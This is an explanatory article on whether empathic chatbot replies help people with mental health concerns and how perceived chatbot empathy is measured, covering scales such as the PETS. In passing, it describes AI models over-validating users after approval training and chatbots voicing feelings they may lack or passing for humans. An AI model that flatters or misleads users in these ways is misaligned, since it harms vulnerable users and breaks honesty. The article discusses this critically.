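# Whether empathic AI replies help people with mental health concerns, and how a chatbot's affective empathy is measured

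## What empathy means for a person and for a chatbot

The term "empathic AI" loosely refers to chatbots and other conversational programs whose replies express understanding of a user's feelings or concern about them. Most now run on large language models, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do, and people talk to them about grief, anxiety and trouble at home. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which almost one in four American adults, and 13% of adolescents, had turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Readers often judge the replies more empathic than those of doctors or trained helpers. Whether the replies help with depression or anxiety is a separate question, and it is hard to answer partly because researchers use "empathy" to mean several different things.

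Suppose a woman writes that her mother died in March, that everyone at work assumes she is over it, and that this morning she sat in the office car park for an hour, unable to go in. One reply might be, "It sounds as if you spend the whole day acting fine for other people, and this morning you couldn't keep it up." Another might be, "My heart aches reading this. I'm so sorry. I can feel how heavy that hour in the car was."

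The reply about acting fine shows cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person feels and why, without necessarily feeling it. She never mentioned acting, so the writer inferred it from the contrast between her colleagues' assumption and the hour in the car, and could be wrong. The aching-heart reply shows affective empathy, which means sharing another person's emotion or resonating with it. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* describes the contrast as "I understand what you feel" against "I feel what you feel". A writer can share a mood while knowing very little about its cause. The aching-heart reply, for example, would suit almost anyone who had had a bad morning if the car were changed to a kitchen.

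Either reply would also show empathic concern if it included a question about whether a friend could drive in with her tomorrow. Empathic concern means caring about another's welfare and wanting to help. Many psychologists call this compassion or sympathy, and they disagree about how to classify it. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* treats it as part of emotional empathy, along with feeling the same emotion and becoming distressed oneself. Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, and his coauthors put concern in a separate category from perspective taking and "vicarious affect" (their term for catching another's emotion). They want researchers to name the part they mean instead of making claims about "empathy" in general.

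A person who writes that their heart aches may be reporting a feeling. A chatbot can write the same sentence, but philosophers dispute whether it could feel anything. Most chatbot studies avoid this dispute by measuring expressed or perceived empathy instead. Expressed empathy is the empathy that can be read in the words of a reply, whether or not there is any feeling behind them. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, uses the neutral term "expressions of empathy" to avoid the same dispute. Perceived empathy is how empathic a recipient or observer judges the reply or the chatbot to be. So when a chatbot study reports high "affective empathy", it usually means that the replies contained warmth, concern or talk of shared feeling.

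*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human language, but rate the same text as less empathic when they think a machine wrote it. A perceived-empathy score therefore depends partly on what the reader believes about the author.

### Three claims about an empathic reply

People who say empathic chatbots help may mean that the replies read as empathic, that recipients feel understood, or that their symptoms ease. Each claim needs different evidence, and writers on the subject easily switch from one to another.

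To show that a reply reads as empathic, researchers need third-party raters, who score replies written for someone else. The raters should see human and AI answers to the same message without knowing which is which. If ten raters agreed that the aching-heart reply was the warmer of the two, that would settle whether it reads as empathic.

Only the woman in the car park can report whether she feels understood. Psychologists often call this "feeling heard", meaning the recipient's own sense that someone has understood them and taken them seriously. To test it, researchers must recruit people who bring troubles of their own, randomly assign each a type of reply, and then ask how the reply made them feel. Inzlicht and his coauthors point out that early research had mostly polled third parties, and that a highly proficient expression of empathy could still leave the recipient unmoved. For example,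 a stranger may find the guess about acting fine perceptive, while the woman knows that she has not been acting at all and simply dreads her manager.

Showing that a chatbot eases symptoms requires a trial that lasts weeks, measures symptoms on a clinical scale at the start and end, and includes a comparison group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later without help, so improvement among users proves little by itself. An active control group, which gets some other treatment or activity, makes for a harder test than a waitlist group, which gets nothing during the trial. Even if a chatbot's users improve more than the control group, the difference may come from its breathing exercises or reminders. To attribute the difference to empathy, researchers would have to vary the empathy and hold everything else fixed.

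### Alliance, symptom scales and effect sizes

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between client and therapist. In the most widely used account, by the psychologist Edward Bordin, it consists of agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy and a bond between the two people. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies of face-to-face therapy and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. The correlation was nearly the same for therapy over the internet. They also separate alliance from empathy, because an observer can point to a particular statement as an empathic response, whereas the alliance builds up over the whole treatment. *How do users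 of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* notes that Bordin wrote of an alliance with a "change agent", a term that can include software. Trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy have measured alliance only patchily, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

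Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) did look at the parts of the alliance separately. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, they analysed 117 adults with cancer who used a relaxation app with a chatbot called Lumy. Lumy followed fixed rules, and its designers had written it to express empathy, use the person's nickname and celebrate achievements. At week four, users scored their bond with Lumy at 4.04 out of 5, agreement on goals at 3.46 and agreement on tasks at 2.79. Higher scores for tasks and goals were associated with lower distress at week ten (partial correlations of −0.20 and −0.19). The bond score had a weaker correlation of −0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results don't establish that the bond matters less, because many users gave it top marks, which left little variation to correlate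 with distress, the margins of error overlap heavily, and another 160 people had too little follow-up data to be included. Still, these users tended to feel supported and understood by Lumy, and that feeling poorly predicted their distress six weeks later.

Most trials measure symptoms with two short questionnaires about the previous two weeks. Each item scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The PHQ-9 has nine items on depression and runs from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) sets thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. In its sample, patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with major depression averaged 17.1, and patients with no depressive disorder averaged 3.3. The GAD-7 has seven items on anxiety and runs from 0 to 21. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke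 and colleagues, 2006) sets its thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 to match the PHQ-9. A high score is a reason for further assessment, not a diagnosis. On the GAD-7, 89% of patients with the disorder scored 10 or more, but so did 18% of those without it. Some studies, such as *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, count a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 as a clinically meaningful improvement. Neither questionnaire has an item about being understood, and because both cover two weeks, one comforting exchange can hardly change the total.

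Trials use different scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If chatbot users average 10 on the PHQ-9 after eight weeks, a waitlist group averages 13, and the standard deviation is 6, then d is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. That standard deviation is close to the 6.1 that Kroenke and his coauthors found among patients with major depression. With a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen user would score lower than a randomly chosen waitlisted person about 64 times in 100, assuming bell-shaped scores. Many pooled analyses report Hedges' g, which *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* describes as nearly the same number with a small correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though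 *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these benchmarks arbitrary and advises against rigid use. They can mislead because d also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the trial had admitted only people with similar scores, so that the standard deviation was 4, the same three-point difference would have given a d of 0.75.

### From ELIZA to language models

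Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the first famous conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist like Carl Rogers, who reflected his clients' words back to them. The program searched the typed sentence for a keyword, exchanged "my" for "your" and "I" for "you", and put what remained into a template. It could answer a sentence about a mother with "Tell me more about your family" and a sentence with no keyword with something like "Please go on", but it had no representation of grief or mothers. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

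Later developers wrote the sympathetic replies by hand. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of empathic mental health chatbots, and several of the designs use such replies. One chatbot, EMMA, inferred the user's mood from phone sensors, suggested a suitable wellness activity, and picked at random from a stock of emotionally expressive phrases. Another estimated how much emotion a message contained and followed a decision tree to a prepared reply. Lumy also uses scripted replies. Developers can read every sentence of a script before any user does, which matters a good deal when the user may be suicidal. But a script has a limited range of replies, so the woman in the car park would get the line for "sad", and probably the same line the next time she was sad.

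Large language models removed that limit. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a large amount of human writing, which includes many people consoling one another. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares the result to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses. One friend may change the subject and another may lecture, but on this view, which the Association for Psychological Science reports, such lapses cancel out across many responses and the user receives a synthesis of human empathy.

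A model trained only to predict text can produce cruel replies as well as kind ones, because the writing it learns from contains both. Developers therefore add a stage of training on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. If the judges like warm and validating answers, the model learns to write them. This stage is something like a large rating study, so the resulting models are unlikely to do badly on the first claim above, that a reply reads as empathic, when third parties rate them. It doesn't test whether the replies help, because the judges cannot know whether anyone's PHQ-9 score fell. It can also produce over-validation, which means affirming a person's feelings or beliefs when questioning them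 would serve the person better.

### What researchers call "empathic AI"

The psychoanalyst Theodor Reik complained in 1935 that empathy had "come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing". Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) quote him at the start of *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a scoping review, which maps how a field uses a concept. They counted papers on a major preprint archive for AI research with "empathy" or a related adjective in the title or abstract and found 2 from 2015, 42 from 2020 and 328 from 2025. The count for "compassion" rose only from 74 to 131 over the same decade.

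Their table of terms shows how much definitions vary. In general use, empathy involves both understanding a feeling and sharing it. In health care, it usually means understanding a patient's feeling without sharing it, and communicating that understanding. Howcroft and his coauthors argue that a chatbot could plausibly meet the health care definition, and that critics who require it to feel hold machines to a stricter standard than clinicians. Many psychologists use "sympathy" to mean concern, but palliative care patients in one study saw it as shallow pity. The protocol also separates artificial empathy, the outward behaviour of a system, from computational empathy, the processing that detects an emotion and generates a response. A program could correctly label the car park message as grief but reply with a list of opening hours, while another could tell every user that its heart aches without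 detecting any emotion.

The planned review will leave out studies in which raters score replies for "empathy" but the researchers neither define the word nor describe what the system does to convey it. Howcroft and his coauthors concede that this may exclude a substantial part of the literature. They expect to publish the review in 2027, so the size of that part is not yet known.

Sanjeewa's smaller set has 19 studies, all of chatbots meant to be empathic, but only 5 explicitly defined empathy. One defined it as the ability to feel the emotions and experiences of others. Another definition was that the chatbot should give the impression of a trustworthy partner with "a detached point of view on things", which is close to the opposite. Five studies measured the chatbot's empathy directly. In one of these, three young men from a technical university rated replies for "emotional relevance".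 Two studies used the PHQ to test whether the chatbot's users were less depressed.

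## Whether a system without feelings can empathise, and whether that matters

One of the studies in Sanjeewa's review defined empathy as the ability to feel the emotions of others. If chatbots feel nothing, they cannot meet that definition. Gabriels and Goffin (2026), in *Therapy chatbots and emotional complexity*, ask whether therapy chatbots "really empathise". The worry is common among ethicists, and 29 of the 101 articles covered by the scoping review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* mention empathy or a lack of humanness.

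The case against machine empathy runs roughly as follows:

1. Affective empathy means sharing another person's emotion or resonating with it.
2. Only something that has emotions can do this.
3. Chatbots have no emotions.
4. So chatbots have no affective empathy.
5. Some of the good that empathy does for people in distress depends on the helper actually having it.
6. So chatbots cannot do people that good.

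Most writers on both sides either accept that chatbots have no emotions or set the question aside. The first four steps of the argument are largely about what "empathy" means, and someone could accept them all and still expect a chatbot to relieve depression, as a self-help book sometimes does. Whether the argument bears on anyone's recovery depends on premise 5.

### Empathy as emotional attention

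*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) defends that premise for medicine and nursing, and concludes that empathic AI is "either impossible or unethical". It defines clinical empathy as using emotion to guide how one imagines what a particular moment feels like to the patient. The doctor resonates with the patient's mood, which directs the doctor's attention, and closer attention makes the patient's situation easier to imagine. For example, a doctor who winced on hearing about a bereaved patient's hour in the car park would ask about that hour rather than about bereavement in general.

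They link this kind of attention to better care. Patients drop emotional hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor has noticed. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations, and trust best predicts whether they do. That trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried about worrying things. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis later sought treatment and support groups more actively.

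All of this evidence concerns what patients perceived in human doctors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors' worry had to be real. To support their conclusion, Montemayor and colleagues need to show that a machine could not produce the same perception, or that it would be wrong to let it.

They base their claim that AI could not empathise on how people come to know one another's feelings. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that we find ourselves moved by other people and imagine their feelings from there, rather than observing a face, matching it to our own past expressions and inferring a feeling. AI, they argue, can only infer. It also has no intention to help, so they conclude that when its reply suits the patient, it does so by accident. This last step seems too quick, because a smoke alarm has no intention of saving anyone, yet it doesn't go off in a fire by accident.

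Montemayor and colleagues deny that the whole argument is about consciousness. They write that the giver of empathy needs no special felt experience (what philosophers call "qualia"), but that both parties must be emotional beings, and the giver's attention must follow the patient's shifts of mood out of a motive to help. This is in tension with their earlier appeal to visceral, biological emotion. They also concede that the clinical benefits require the patient to feel empathised with, and leave open which feelings the giver needs. Experiments would then have to establish whether a chatbot can make a patient feel that way.

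Critics also disagree about whether a chatbot can have cognitive empathy. Montemayor and colleagues allow that AI may be quite good at it. Kreitmair (2025) rejects this in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, arguing that taking another's perspective requires imagination, which in turn requires a capacity for consciousness. On her view, a program that correctly labels a message as grief still understands nothing.

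### Empathy as a costly choice

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, applies the argument to psychotherapy. "Empathy is hard work," she told an audience in February 2026, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). People have limited time, attention and emotional energy. They often avoid empathising when given the choice, and they empathise with family and friends before strangers. So when somebody does make the effort, the recipient learns that they matter to that person. A chatbot replies without effort and would answer the next user just as warmly, so its warmth doesn't show users that they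 matter to it.

Kreitmair makes a similar point about choice. She argues that recognition, Hegel's term for one person treating another as a person whose reasons count, must be free and mutual. A doctor's attention to a patient's concerns means something because she could have dismissed them. Kind words forced from someone dangling off a skyscraper would mean nothing, and Kreitmair ranks a chatbot's words below even those. Desmond Ong, in the Association for Psychological Science article, argues that who is speaking also matters for a practical reason, because empathy between people builds a relationship that either can draw on later. For example, if a friend drives over to the car park, the woman can probably ring that friend next month too.

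The argument applies better to friends than to professionals. A helpline volunteer listens to whoever calls, so callers can't conclude that they are especially important to the volunteer. Yet Rubin and colleagues expect that people will still need other people on helplines, because callers mainly want someone to talk to. If they are right, the volunteer's effort may matter more to callers than being singled out.

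The argument also depends on what the recipient believes. A patient who mistakes a stock phrase from a tired doctor for a considered reply is still reassured. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (BFHU, 2025) reports that in Perry's experiments, people felt less warmly about a reply they had taken to be human when they suspected that AI had helped to write it. If the argument is right, a chatbot that passed for a person would give the full benefit until the user found out, which is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to be both honest and consoling.

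### The reply from the recipient's side

Inzlicht and colleagues focus instead on how an expression of empathy affects the person who receives it. They think people can feel cared for by something they know is a simulation, much as viewers become attached to television characters.

Inzlicht and colleagues also think machines avoid some faults of human empathy. People tire of empathising, and they empathise less with strangers and with people outside their own ethnic or religious group. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, the sympathy it expressed didn't fade with repetition or vary between groups, and it cited fairness when it declined to put the person it was consoling ahead of others. This evidence is weak because it comes from their own informal testing of one chatbot. A chatbot can also be equally warm to everyone while understanding some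 groups less well. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, point out that language models learn disproportionately from the groups who supply most of the text, so replies may be less accurate and less safe for everyone else.

Another reply is that critics compare actual chatbots with ideal clinicians. *Empathy by Design* (2025), a review from the University of Nottingham, cites a study in which clinicians interrupted patients after a median of 11 seconds. The review treats remembering a person's history and adjusting to their mood as engineering problems, though it accepts that AI does not consciously intend to help.

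Inzlicht and colleagues are more cautious than their title, *In praise of empathic AI*, suggests. They grant that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and call this an open empirical question. They also worry that AI's inexhaustible sympathy could make ordinary human sympathy seem grudging, and that people may lose the habit of offering it. The two camps have since worked together. Perry, Inzlicht and others wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, and Perry and Cameron (2026) edited *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*, a volume by psychologists, philosophers and engineers.

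### Feeling, deception and benefit

Both sides shift between asking whether the system feels, whether the user is deceived, and whether the user benefits. There is much more evidence on some of these questions than on others.

No rating study or clinical trial can show whether a chatbot feels. In its exchanges with Inzlicht and colleagues, ChatGPT used the language of shared feeling but also said that it cannot share feelings as people do. Training on human writing and human approval would produce both kinds of statement whether or not ChatGPT felt anything.

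Researchers can partly test whether empathic AI deceives users by asking them what they believe. The clearest case of deception is a user who thinks a person wrote the reply. Inzlicht and colleagues call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without transparency, so the two sides agree on this case. Cases where the user knows the reply comes from an AI are harder. Kreitmair describes a demonstration in which a voice agent called Linda phones a discharged heart patient, played by an actor. Linda introduces itself as an AI and shortly afterwards says, "I'm relieved you're back home." The patient knows an AI is calling, but the sentence is still false if Linda feels no relief. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog raises the same problem about "I understand, James", a line from the website of Limbic, whose chatbot the NHS uses. Users can also be deceived about a chatbot's competence.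 Quartz (2026) reports that the American Psychological Association asked the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 to investigate chatbots marketed as therapists.

One answer to the charge that empathic chatbots deceive users is that people who know a chatbot has no feelings are engaged in make-believe, much like readers of a novel. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider such proposals in light of the worry that people respond to chatbots as if they were real persons, and become dependent or open to exploitation. The comparison with fiction works best for users who can stop pretending at will, and badly for someone with dementia who believes the sympathy is real. Montemayor and colleagues think that deceiving such a patient is wrong even if the patient feels better.

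They are more lenient when the user is a competent adult who knows what the program is. They would accept a "smart journal" that reflects the user's emotions back, and say it might help, though they don't expect it to bring the benefits of a doctor's empathy. They object to calling it empathy, because health systems short of money could use the word to lower what patients expect from staff. This objection would stand even if every user improved, because it concerns the effect on medicine rather than on users.

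Trials can test whether users benefit from a chatbot's replies. The answer doesn't follow from whether the chatbot can empathise or whether users are deceived about it. A patient may recover despite being deceived, or fail to recover despite being well informed. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man who used ChatGPT said, "I felt cared for and listened to", while noting that he wasn't talking to a human. His remark shows that at least some people can feel cared for while knowing this, but it doesn't show whether his symptoms improved.

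Premise 5 faces a further difficulty when the help is text. Suppose two people receive the same message and hold the same beliefs about who wrote it, but only one of the writers felt anything. The writer's feeling can reach the reader only through the words and those beliefs, so the message should help both readers equally. In person, the helper's feeling can also be visible. One person quoted in *A bridge, not a destination*, an analysis of YouTube comments, said that their therapist's visible horror at their childhood was what began to heal them.

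Having feelings might also change what a helper says. Rahsepar Meadi, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does a lack of emotions make chatbots unfit to be psychotherapists?* that a chatbot without emotions cannot use countertransference, the therapist's own emotional reaction to a client. For example, a therapist who notices that she feels oddly bored may realise that the client is avoiding something. They worry that chatbots will therefore do more harm and less good, and say that this needs testing. If they are right, the effects should be visible in the conversations and in the outcomes.

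### What each side expects to happen

Montemayor and colleagues' account implies that people will hold back the important part of their story from something that cannot be moved by it. Inzlicht and colleagues expect the opposite, citing research in which people revealed more to virtual agents because they feared judgement less. They could both be right, because people who are ashamed need a listener who won't judge them, while people who are grieving may need one who will be affected. A 20-year-old man in the ChatGPT study gave reasons that partly fit both views. He opened up about his father's death because the replies seemed like those of someone who cared, and because he didn't feel he was being a burden.

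If people trust a helper because they can see that the helper is worried, they should trust a chatbot less and follow less of its advice. Yirmiya, of University College London, treats epistemic trust as critical to change in therapy. Epistemic trust is roughly a readiness to take what another person tells you as reliable and relevant to you. Inzlicht and colleagues cite work in which people became more willing to take advice from AI as they had good experiences with it. To find out whether trust depends on seeing worry or on good experiences, researchers would need to record whether users do the exercises and keep appointments, as well as whether they say they trust the program.

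Rubin and colleagues make the most specific forecast about lasting benefit. They sort patients by how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection, and expect chatbots to meet the wish for tools much better. They also cite a therapist-guided internet treatment in which people's relationship with the program predicted symptom reduction, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they stuck with the treatment. So a chatbot might help the people who keep using it, but more people might drop out. They fear that repeat helpline callers could get worse and that some other users could become dependent. Inzlicht and colleagues hope that reliable sympathy will reduce loneliness and depression, but regard the long-term effects as unknown. A single comforting session is too short to test these forecasts, and even a four-week trial of relationship-seeking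 AI shows only the early effects.

The critics' claim is only about the part of the benefit that comes from empathy, so a trial in which chatbot users improved would not by itself refute it. The closest test would be to give people identical replies, vary whether they believe a person wrote them, and track their symptoms for long enough to see any difference. This would test Perry's claim about perceived effort, but not whether the writer's actual feelings matter, because no experimenter can switch feelings on and off in a chatbot.

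### What a score for affective empathy can measure

If affective empathy requires feeling, no current scale measures it in a chatbot. Raters and users can score only the empathy it expresses or the empathy they perceive. A chatbot's answers to an empathy questionnaire are just more text, and don't show whether it feels anything. The same scales don't measure feeling in human helpers either, but researchers can at least assume that a human helper is capable of it.

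Howcroft and colleagues describe a health care definition of empathy that doesn't require shared feeling. The difficulty is smaller under this definition because the patient can say whether the chatbot understood correctly.

Items about shared feeling are harder to interpret. A user who strongly disagrees that "the chatbot felt my sadness with me" may have found the reply cold, or may have liked it but believe that software feels nothing. In experiments summarised by Harvard D3, telling people that a machine wrote the reply hardly changed their ratings of cognitive empathy, but lowered their ratings of messages that expressed shared feeling and care. A questionnaire could distinguish these two reasons for disagreeing by asking separately whether the reply expressed shared feeling, whether the user thinks the chatbot felt anything, and whether she felt less alone after reading it.

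## Questionnaires that ask people to rate a chatbot's empathy

Most empathy questionnaires ask people to rate their own empathy. In the best known, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (Mark Davis, 1980), people rate how well 28 statements describe them. The statements fall into four groups: empathic concern, perspective-taking, fantasy and personal distress. Perspective-taking is the habit of looking at things from someone else's point of view, fantasy is the tendency to imagine oneself as a character in a novel or film, and personal distress is one's own unease in tense situations such as emergencies. Researchers would learn little from a chatbot's own answers, so they reword the statements and have users rate the chatbot instead.

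Scales are easiest to reword for chatbots when they already ask the recipient of empathy to do the rating. In the CARE measure, developed for general practice, patients rate ten aspects of a consultation from poor to excellent, including whether the doctor listened and understood their concerns. Most of these items still make sense with "chatbot" in place of "doctor", because patients can judge them from the conversation. The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, in which clients rate their therapist, is harder to convert. One of its four scales measures congruence, roughly whether the therapist's words match what the therapist feels. As with statements about shared feeling, a low score for a chatbot might only mean that the user believes software feels nothing.

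One study in Sanjeewa's review used Barrett-Lennard's account of empathy as a cycle, in which the listener resonates with the speaker and responds, and the speaker takes in the response. The study's 23 volunteers rated the empathy of several chatbot personas, and 75% agreed that a persona called Kai was empathic. Users can observe a chatbot's response and report whether they took it in, but they can only guess whether the chatbot resonated with them.

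### Personal distress in a machine

In *Empathy in action*, Lee, Shin and Yoo used a version of Davis's index for conversational agents with 200 chatbot users in South Korea. The users rated 16 statements from 1 to 5, four for each of Davis's groups. The personal distress statements are the hardest to adapt. Those about perspective-taking and empathic concern adapt fairly well, since a user can judge whether a chatbot "revealed kindness". The fantasy statements change meaning, because Davis's were about getting absorbed in fiction, whereas these users rated whether the chatbot gave creative or surprising answers. Such answers could therefore raise a chatbot's score.

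Personal distress changes even more in the adapted version. In a person, it is a private feeling that can interfere with helping, because people overwhelmed by someone else's pain may attend to their own discomfort first. In the adapted version, users rate whether the chatbot "became emotionally unstable when the user gave pressure", showed distress in a troubling situation, or expressed displeasure at harassment. These are all outward behaviors, and they include anger as well as anxiety. A chatbot that calmly objected to abuse could therefore score as distressed, and users who had never put their chatbot under pressure had little basis for their ratings.

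It is also unclear whether a high score for personal distress is good. If a chatbot told the woman in the car park that it couldn't bear to hear any more, she might end up comforting it. The ETRI results suggest that users saw the chatbot's distress as separate from its care for them. Empathic concern scores had a correlation of 0.79 with perspective-taking scores, but only 0.18 with personal distress scores. If all four groups were added into one total, a chatbot that showed more distress would get a higher empathy score.

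Lee and colleagues also modelled which qualities of a chatbot went with each score. Emotional expressivity was the strongest predictor of the chatbot's perceived personal distress (standardised coefficient 0.47), so the emotional language that designers add for warmth may also make a chatbot seem unstable. Personalised replies went with slightly less distress (−0.17). Lee and colleagues suggest that such replies ease the user's own anxiety, but the items concern the chatbot's distress. The two are easy to confuse because "personal distress" could refer to either. Some of the model's other links are less informative than they look. For example, users who agreed that the chatbot seemed to understand their emotions (an "active listening" item) also agreed that it seemed to understand their needs (a perspective-taking item), but these items are nearly the same question.

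### How researchers built the PETS

In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed a new scale from scratch. Earlier researchers had mostly reworded scales designed for people, often without checking that the new versions worked, and people might not think about a machine's empathy as they think about a person's. The researchers interviewed 18 specialists, mainly in psychology and human-computer interaction, and used the interviews to write 100 statements about what makes a system empathic. Eight other experts rated each statement's relevance. The researchers dropped 55 statements that at most half of these experts had judged relevant, and a discussion group then cut the remaining 45 to 38.

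Next, 324 people recruited online each read or heard one of 18 short scenarios, imagined being the user, and rated the system on all 38 statements. The scenarios covered nine situations, each in two versions. In one pair, an anxious patient in a doctor's waiting room met either a robot that offered comfort or a kiosk that collected medical information.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who say that a system understood their goals nearly always say that it also understood their needs, the two statements probably reflect a single impression, or "factor". After removing statements with lopsided or redundant ratings, the researchers had 26 left, which formed two factors. They kept the 12 statements with loadings of at least 0.75, where a loading measures how closely a statement's ratings follow a factor.

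This first analysis was exploratory, meaning that the data determined the grouping. The researchers then ran a confirmatory analysis, fixing the grouping in advance and checking whether it fitted ratings from new people. They showed 200 people videos of four new scenarios. The fit was not quite good enough, so they dropped two more statements. The remaining ten fitted well in a further sample of 100 people.

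Schmidmaier and colleagues named the factors "emotional responsiveness" and "understanding and trust". The names correspond only loosely to affective and cognitive empathy, as their own classification of the items makes clear:

| Factor | What the user rates | What the item mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | It considered my mental state | Cognitive empathy |
| Emotional responsiveness | It seemed emotionally intelligent | Cognitive empathy |
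| Emotional responsiveness | It expressed emotions | Affective empathy |
| Emotional responsiveness | It sympathised with me | Empathic concern |
| Emotional responsiveness | It showed interest in me | Cognitive and affective empathy |
| Emotional responsiveness | It helped me cope with an emotional situation | The result of empathy |
| Understanding and trust | It understood my goals | Cognitive empathy |
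| Understanding and trust | It understood my needs | Cognitive empathy |
| Understanding and trust | It understood my intentions | Cognitive empathy |
| Understanding and trust | I trusted it | Trust |

None of the ten items is about shared feeling. The original list included "The system shared my feelings", but the researchers removed it in the statistical screening before the factor analysis. "The system cared about me" was included in the analysis, but its loading of 0.68 fell below the cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that the scale leaves out whether the system experiences anything. A high score for emotional responsiveness therefore means that the user found the system attentive, expressive and helpful with feelings, which differs considerably from affective empathy in the strict sense.

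### Scoring the PETS, with an example from melanoma care

Users answer each item on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The score for emotional responsiveness (ER) is the average of its six items, and the score for understanding and trust (UT) is the average of its four. The total weights them by their number of items:

PETS = 0.6 × ER + 0.4 × UT

Suppose the woman in the car park rates the aching-heart reply 60, 70, 90, 80, 50 and 40 on the emotional items, and 30, 40, 40 and 50 on the others. Then ER is 65, UT is 40, and the total is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 40 = 55. The total alone would not show her main complaint, that the reply was warm but missed the point.

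The original article gives scores for its four video scenarios so that other researchers can compare their own systems. The published UT scores appear to be about a third too low. For example, an empathic robot that kept a player company during a board game has an ER of 76.2, a UT of 49.7 and a total of 75.5, but the formula gives that total only if UT is about 74.5. The UT scores for the other three scenarios are off by the same proportion, as if someone had divided the sum of four items by six. A researcher who relied on these UT scores could conclude that a mediocre chatbot was unusually good at understanding people.

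In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (2026), Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues applied the scale to cancer information. They wrote five questions from the standpoint of a young patient with metastatic melanoma and put each to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini five times, for 75 replies. Two medical students scored the replies on the PETS items, using a 10-point scale instead of the slider. ChatGPT averaged 6.36 on understanding and trust and 5.35 on emotional responsiveness. The formula gives it a total of 0.6 × 5.35 + 0.4 × 6.36, or about 5.75, which would be roughly 53 on the original scale if the students' scale ran from 1 to 10.

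Jafarnia and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that chatbots are better at cognitive empathy than at emotional response, but much of the average gap may come from the mix of questions. When the patient was afraid of the cancer spreading, ChatGPT scored 7.60 on understanding and trust and 7.53 on emotional responsiveness. When the patient asked about the role of genetics, it scored 6.97 and 4.33. A question about genetics gives a chatbot little emotion to respond to, but a clear factual answer can still score well on trust and on understanding the user's goals.

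The students also had to answer on the patient's behalf, judging whether a reply "understood my needs" when the needs were someone else's. Jafarnia and colleagues did not calculate how closely the two students agreed. The comparison between chatbots is also questionable, because the published PETS averages and standard deviations for Copilot and Gemini are identical to two decimal places on four of the five questions. This is almost certainly an error in the table.

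### Ratings by people in real conversations

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from people who used a chatbot for their own needs, whereas the people who tested the PETS only imagined using the systems. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations, each with one of four chatbots, including GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 instructed to be more empathic. About 30% of the conversations concerned a personal issue and 26% an issue at work. The rest were information tasks, such as help with writing.

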